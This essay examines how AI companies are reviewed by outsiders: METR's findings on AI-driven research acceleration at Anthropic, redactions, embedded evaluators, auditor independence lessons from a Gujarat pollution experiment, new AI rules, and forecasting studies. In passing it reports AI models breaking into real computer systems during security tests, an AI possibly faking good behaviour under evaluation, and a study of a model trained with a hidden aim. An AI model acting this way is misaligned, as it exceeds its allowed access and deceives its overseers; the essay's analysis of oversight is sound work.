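| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when other companies' models are included | 1.4 times |
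| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less finely tuned to tests than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress had exactly doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the additional 1.0, so AI alone would have produced a 1.8-fold acceleration. This is below 2, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may depend on how strictly it reads "plausibly due to AI".

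Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the public report that the threshold "has already been crossed". A few days earlier, in a filing before its share sale, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The two assessments differ by months at most, but a warning threshold is useful only if the company recognises in time that it has been met.

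METR's judgement about the models of 15 July appeared 16 weeks later. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it had by then made as much progress as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

METR's findings are more credible because they seem to have surprised METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. He was not surprised himself, since people inside the companies had been warning about this for months.

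### Who decides what the public can read

METR worked under different terms for each review, and the terms changed quickly in the autumn of 2026:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October review of misalignment | The internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| November work on research acceleration | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
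| Embedded team, announced in October | Almost everything available to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto over risk analysis |

Anthropic had the most control over the October review and removed nothing from it. METR made small wording changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish those conclusions. It listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts include METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further.

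The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. The October reviewers had seen few secrets, so there was little to redact, while the November team had seen many. Even with the redactions, the public learned more from the November investigation than it would have from a light review that Anthropic left unredacted.

A veto can still mislead the public if the company blocks only reviews that the public doesn't know about. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers will see six favourable reviews out of seven and no sign that any are missing. The danger is smaller if evaluators announce each review before they know the result. Anthropic allowed METR's critical October review to appear, which is some evidence that it was not using its veto this way.

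METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable on safety as well as commercial grounds, since competitors could have copied Anthropic's methods if METR had explained exactly how the company doubled its speed. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and Anthropic decides what to redact. Readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction served safety or the company's commercial advantage.

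METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions matter more, because other experts might have reached different conclusions from the same data.

Such a review can be run differently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that, except where the report said otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

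### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun doing this with a team from METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team.

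Anthropic argues it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how a model might fake good behaviour in a test. It says they must also be independent, with no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

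Preparing for an outside review can expose problems that an organisation's own search missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff found records the search had missed, including a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

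Preparing records for METR led Anthropic's staff to check an assumption about which tests had been connected to the internet, and they found the fourth break-in. They might have found it eventually anyway, but the episode fits the experiments Kunda reviewed, in which people showed less bias when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify themselves.

### Whether METR is a real check

*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes METR as an "independent monitoring group". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei made his promise, argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority.

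On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw altogether under the same standard.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, which avoided the most obvious conflict of interest. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, and says other AI companies have also given it access and free use. Money is therefore probably less of a problem than friendship and the need to be invited back. An evaluator who knows the researchers personally may find it hard to imagine that they are deceiving themselves.

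Those ties could also bias METR towards alarm, because many people in AI safety, including some at Anthropic, already expect rapid and dangerous progress. Critics could cite the shared office as a reason to suspect METR of either going easy on Anthropic or exaggerating the danger.

METR's later conduct partly answers the criticism. In the two months after Gyges wrote, METR called Anthropic's main argument about misalignment far from adequate, reported that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested, and found that the company might have crossed its own threshold without saying so. A captured reviewer would probably not have published those findings a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk each time, and outsiders cannot judge how much METR's personal ties influenced that.

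The criticism about staffing is harder to answer. Eleven weeks' work by two and a half people is about half a year's work by one person. Rasmussen had about 60 people to study two reactors, which did not change during the study. The embedded team of six is an improvement, but it has to understand a company that is using thousands of AI agents to change its products faster than before.

Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks the authority to do a regulator's job. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. METR also cannot delay a model, demand a document or impose a penalty. It can only publish what it finds or stop cooperating, and Anthropic could survive either. Gyges considers the comparison so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade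 oversight. That goes too far, since Amodei also called for government involvement in setting standards.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes a different view of METR's role. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies, because their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or refute. The verbal ratings in Anthropic's reports are a good example. Cotra wants evaluators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy good practices, and scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from haste, could help set standards.

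Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators. If METR published only a verdict, outsiders couldn't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra says a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in could interpret the evidence about as well as METR's staff.

If METR's job is to inform other people, it has less need of formal authority, but the redactions become a more serious problem. Most of the best evidence is missing from the November assessment, so a careful reader cannot interpret the evidence as well as METR could. For the finding that matters most to the pace of AI development, the public has to trust METR's judgement, which is what Cotra wanted to avoid.

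Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for permitting the investigation and would rather have a redacted report than none. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A committee could examine it without publishing details that might help competitors, and Anthropic would have no right to redact it first.

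## Who pays the auditor: a field experiment and the new rules for AI companies

METR could examine Anthropic only because Anthropic had invited it, and Anthropic can withdraw the invitation. Most auditors depend even more on the organisations they examine, because those organisations also pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing who chose and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Earlier research on the question was mainly theoretical.

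### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Since 1996 the state had required its dirtier factories to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

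Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely read them. Factory owners went to court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did nothing with the results, but they lost.

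The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked 233 at random and, with the regulator's help, changed the system for them for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
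3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the true pollution under both arrangements.

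### What the repeat measurements showed

The legal limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures lay just below the limit, where few of the colleges' readings were. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

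| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

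The reform removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant it was assigned to than at one that hired it. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

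The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. When they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, under 10% of its responses were that severe, so only plants that expected a severe penalty feared an honest audit.

The evidence that the reform cut pollution is weaker than the evidence that it made auditors more honest. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated effect on pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues also tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers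 had not randomised when it started. They warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

### Auditors who believe their own biased judgement

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known they were making up numbers. Someone evaluating AI systems is much less likely to invent a measurement, but may sincerely find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous result more convincing.

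Laboratory experiments suggest that this kind of bias is hard to remove. In *Harvard Business Review* in 2002, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described one in which students valued a fictional company. Some played its buyer or seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. Everyone read the same information. At the end, the experimenters asked the auditors for their private estimates of the company's true value and promised to reward them for coming close to the judgement of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors did.

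*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) likewise found that working for one side affected people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Participants' public statements were consistent with their private judgements, so they apparently believed their biased assessments. One explanation is that self-interest influences people quickly and automatically, whereas professional duty takes deliberate thought, so the evidence already looks favourable to the client by the time an auditor tries to be fair.

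Two differences may explain why paying for accuracy appeared to work in Gujarat but not in the laboratory. The Gujarat reform also took away the plants' power to choose and pay their auditors, while the laboratory auditors kept their clients and were offered a reward on top. The Gujarat auditors could also get the right answer by taking a measurement. The students in the laboratory had to judge what a company was worth, which is closer to judging whether an AI model is safe. A bonus can give someone a reason to stop lying, but it does little for someone who already believes the wrong answer. For AI, then, separating reviewers from the companies probably matters more than rewarding accuracy.

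That separation is very rare. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other American companies, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out of its 2002 reform. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that such conflicts persist for both psychological and political reasons. Individual professionals often do not notice how compromised they have become, and organised interests keep lobbying after public anger about a scandal has faded.

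### The White House accord

AI companies promised outside audits two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which belongs to SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. As Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should have four layers of protection:

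1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

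It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies must also form their internal teams and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. An auditor could therefore start work before there are any standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing.

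Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system, and nobody rechecks a sample of the auditor's work. The board committee is the most useful part of the design, because managers would find it harder to hide a bad report if the auditor also sent it to directors who did not run the project. Before the Challenger launch, for example, the objections of Thiokol's engineers never reached the people at NASA who could have stopped it. But directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a model, so the committee is a better remedy for structural secrecy than for a conflict of interest.

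### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill would have required one every year, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, explain how they use outside evaluators, report serious incidents, and summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

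The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption is fair, because forecasts can be wrong without being dishonest. But it makes the law better suited to catching a company like Exxon, whose public statements contradicted its own research, than one whose staff sincerely believe a biased assessment.

SB 53's protection for employees is stronger. Developers may not punish staff who work on catastrophic risk if they report a substantial danger to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

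This provision has two important gaps. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing some other job may not qualify for protection, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. The list of people to whom staff may report also omits outside evaluators, so the provision might not have protected the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, even if they had told METR about a real danger.

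The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring external review. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires independent evaluators for the most capable models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also commits companies not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

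In Europe, the company still selects its evaluators, but the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model from the market. These powers mainly concern models that a company offers in Europe. They might not have covered the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

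| | Gujarat reform | White House accord | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the reviewer | Researchers, at random | The company | No outside review required | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company | Not applicable | Usually the company |
| Who checks the reviewer's findings | Engineering colleges | Nobody outside the company | Not applicable | The Commission can run its own tests |
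| Who can act | The regulator, by closing the plant | The company's board | The Attorney General, through fines | The Commission, through fines or withdrawal |
| Protection for staff who report danger | Not part of the reform | None | Yes, for staff who work on catastrophic risk | Yes |

All three sets of rules for AI companies leave the choice of reviewer with the company. The laboratory experiments suggest that taking this choice away is the most important change for questions of judgement. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. If each of the accord's six companies paid $50 million a year into a common fund, it would have $300 million a year for evaluators, and Anthropic's annual payment would be about 0.06% of what it raised in November.

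### Extinction risk cannot be measured like smoke

An engineering college can check an auditor's pollution readings by measuring the smoke from the chimney again. AI companies are seriously limited in what they can borrow from the Gujarat experiment, because nobody can check an estimate of the probability that an AI system will cause extinction in this way. Without a true value to compare with the auditor's verdict, no one can pay auditors for accuracy or catch them when they are wrong.

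However, a verdict on extinction risk depends on many smaller facts that a second team can check, such as whether Anthropic's filters against biological weapons ran on contractors' conversations, or whether OpenAI's test agents could reach the internet. Both companies were wrong for weeks or months about whether a safeguard worked, and an outsider could have found the error without any view on the chance of extinction. Repeating a random sample of such checks would also show which auditors were careless.

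Another way to test auditors is to give them a problem whose answer the tester already knows. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. A regulator could use such exercises to decide which evaluators to trust and how much access they need, though an aim that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

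### Few outsiders have the skill

Random assignment works best when there are many competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Many of the staff at these organisations have worked at the AI companies or have friends there. The EU code's exemption for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator shows that its drafters expected a shortage.

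Part of the shortage of evaluators may come from how companies buy reviews. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment needed once the fee covered the cost of a proper audit. A guaranteed income from a common fund might likewise persuade more researchers to become evaluators. Governments can also employ their own evaluators, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. The American nuclear industry's INPO borrows inspectors from competing utilities.

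Even with only three qualified evaluators, a regulator could still assign one of them instead of letting the company choose. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, which would suit AI companies. But a long assignment also gives the evaluator time to make friends at the company. Moore and colleagues found that affiliation with one side was enough to influence judgement, so paying evaluators from a common fund would remove only part of the bias.

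### Review without the power to stop a release

An auditor who finds a serious danger may achieve nothing if the company can release the model anyway. The Gujarat experiment gives this objection some support, because plants that had little to fear from the regulator did not measurably reduce their pollution, even when their audits were honest.

But the auditors had no power over the plants. They measured and reported, and the regulator decided what to do. AI evaluators could work the same way if somebody else had the authority to act on their findings, as the European Commission now does. Separating the two jobs may help, since an evaluator who had to decide whether to halt a product worth billions would come under strong pressure to find it safe.

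Authority alone had not worked in Gujarat either. Before the experiment, the regulator could already close factories, but it made little use of the audits because it did not believe them. A government that could stop an AI release would have the same problem if its information came from reviewers the company chose. Public reports can have some effect even where no regulator can act, because investors, customers and courts may respond to them. But that is a much weaker threat than losing electricity, and the companies have not promised under the accord to publish what their auditors find.

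## Whether insiders or outsiders forecast better: company prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Random assignment and central payment made Gujarat's auditors more honest, but an honest outsider can still forecast badly. If insiders' extra knowledge outweighs their wishful thinking, giving the assessment to outsiders would make it less accurate. Researchers have tested insiders' and outsiders' forecasts on questions that can be settled within weeks or a few years, such as whether a product will launch on time or how well an AI model will score on an exam.

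### Employees who bet on their own company

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 for an on-time product launch trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of an on-time launch at about 70%. In a company's own market, an employee who doubts a project can bet against it instead of arguing with its manager. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied three of the largest company markets in *Corporate Prediction Markets*.

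Google opened its market to all staff in 2005, and 1,465 of them traded in the first two and a half years. They used play money to bet on the company's quarterly goals, such as finishing a project by its deadline or reaching a certain number of Gmail users. Google converted their winnings into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter. Ford invited staff from relevant departments to forecast weekly sales of six models and to predict which new features focus groups would like. The third company, which the published version of Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) does not name, makes basic materials. It invited 58 employees, and the 57 who took part bet mostly on outside events such as commodity prices and elections.

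At Ford, a professional forecaster predicted the same sales figures for the company as the prediction market did. The market's mean squared error (the average of the squared misses, which gives large misses extra weight) was about 25% lower than the forecaster's, so its typical miss was about 14% smaller. With only 78 forecasts to compare, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Google and the third company had no official forecasts, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the markets there with the ranges that in-house experts chose when setting up the contracts. The market's mean squared error was 27% lower than the experts' at Google and 8 to 9% lower at the third company. Those results are very unlikely to be chance, but the experts may not have worked very hard on their ranges.

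Everyone in these comparisons was an insider. The results are good evidence that a crowd of employees can beat one in-house expert, but they do not show how either would do against outsiders. (Cowgill had helped create Google's market, and Zitzewitz had worked for both Google and Ford.)

### Which employees were too optimistic

Google's traders overpaid for contracts on good news, especially about deadlines. Contracts on finishing a project on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points on average, so a project priced at a 50% chance of finishing on time had about a 25% chance. Prices for product quality and user numbers showed no clear bias, and the traders were slightly too pessimistic about outside news. The third company's traders, who rarely bet on their own work, showed almost no bias.

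In Google's prediction markets, the most optimistic bets came disproportionately from people working on the project in question, their friends, and new employees. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. Programmers and staff at the main offices tended to bet against the optimists and earned more. They knew how Google worked, but a missed deadline on someone else's project did not reflect on them. An AI company might therefore get a more realistic view of a safety system by asking experienced engineers who did not build it.

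Some project members may have bet optimistically to impress their managers, since Google displayed the market's prices on its internal home page. But much of the optimism seems to have been sincere. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, the prices of good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, even though the rise gave employees no new reason to impress their managers. The effect disappeared within days.

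The optimism had largely gone by the end of the period, because traders learned from their losses and the worst ones stopped trading. Insiders cannot correct a bias this way when the event has never happened. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, also found that Google's traders underpriced rare events, a bias that would lead them to underestimate the chance of a disaster. An early version of the paper reports that people who sat within a few feet of one another made similar bets, so the market reflected far fewer independent opinions than it had traders.

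### What managers did with unwelcome forecasts

Google had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a particular senior executive post, and traders in its internal prediction market thought it had little chance of succeeding in the next. One of Google's leaders told a company meeting that he was shocked by "the lack of brown-nosing". Managers changed the search and filled the post that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name. Some of the managers may have had a legitimate reason, because employees who learn that an important project is failing have inside information that could affect the share price. Google ran no market on its advertising revenue for the same reason.

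Dan Schwarz, who started a second market at Google in 2020, describes similar resistance in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. At Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, he showed managers staff forecasts of safety measures. A vice president agreed that the forecasts would help information move between divisions, but said his division was trying to restrict that movement. This restriction was deliberate, whereas structural secrecy usually doesn't require intent.

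A market also depends on asking the right questions. In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and asked mostly about Google's own plans. ChatGPT came out six months later and alarmed Google's executives, but employees who worked closely with such models were much less surprised. Schwarz concluded that he should have asked what OpenAI and Microsoft would do. As with the Future Fund and FTX, nobody put the question to people who might have given a useful answer.

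### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of these markets asked about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, did so in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, and Williams gives the breakdown as 80 experts on particular risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier scored tournaments. The tournament had four stages:

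1. Participants made forecasts alone and explained them.
2. They discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams, in which each side tried to persuade the other.
4. Teams read the arguments of another mixed team and revised their forecasts again.

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, but not on extinction by 2100. For the long-run questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk*. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

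The main results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later posts:

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity dies out, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups differed most over AI, where the experts' figure was about eight times as high. Engineers at NASA were also more worried than managers, but both were insiders, while most of the experts in the tournament were not insiders at an AI company. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

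The experts may also have been unusually worried about extinction to begin with. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and people who don't take extinction seriously are unlikely to spend four months discussing it.

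### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to support their existing views because no result would embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

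This fits what Kunda found about motivated reasoning, but it does not show which side was reasoning badly, since the superforecasters barely moved either. The format may also partly explain why neither side moved much. McCluskey complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions, when he wanted to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might overtake people. Another participant recalled that feedback usually took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning and had to rely on their notes.

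Forecasts can be useful to other people even when the forecasters fail to agree. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that policy debates are much harder without a reference set of probabilities to disagree with. A reader who hears that one Anthropic researcher puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% can see that this is far above either group's median.

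### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys can reach far more people than tournaments, but respondents spend only minutes on each answer. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. A disaster with one cause cannot be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so at least one of these figures misrepresents what researchers believe.

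The public's answers are much less stable. Their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the tournament's organisers asked for odds, with examples of very rare events, instead of a percentage. One of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among experts, who had usually thought about the subject before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter.

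The researchers who answer may also differ from those who don't. Grace's 2022 survey had a 17% response rate, and researchers who worry about extinction have more reason to reply. These surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but they give little reason to think the risk is 5% rather than 0.5% or 20%.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers report that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

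| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and this made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technology, and AI happened to be the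 technology that progressed quickly.

The typical member of each group did no better than two very simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume that current trends would continue. The median of all forecasts was far more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule. This supports pooling forecasts from insiders and outsiders rather than searching for one group that is always right.

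### Todd's scoring of recent AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public again underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

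Both Todd and AI researchers greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was a higher forecast than most. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

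The company leaders had a strong financial motive to promise rapid progress, but their predictions were more accurate than the superforecasters'. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. The leaders could also see unreleased models and had some control over the pace of progress.

Still, anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate during a period of rapid progress. Todd's comparison includes many informal statements, and scores on the tests he uses tend to rise together, so the misses provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Other forecasts of the same period look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to one survey predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, against an actual 40.7%, and was seriously wrong on only one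 test, which measured hacking skill. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 researchers in an earlier survey also did well on average. The evidence that company leaders foresee capabilities better than generalists is therefore suggestive, but it comes from a single period of unusually fast progress.

### Why a good forecast of capabilities is not a good forecast of danger

Extinction from AI requires at least that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful system, that it does something extremely dangerous, and that people fail to stop it. Test scores bear mainly on the first of these conditions. If the three chances were 90%, 10% and 10%, the total would be 0.9%. A forecaster who put the first at 30% and got the other two right would arrive at 0.3%, a third of the right answer. One who got the first right and put the other two at 50% each would arrive at 22.5%, 25 times the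 right answer.

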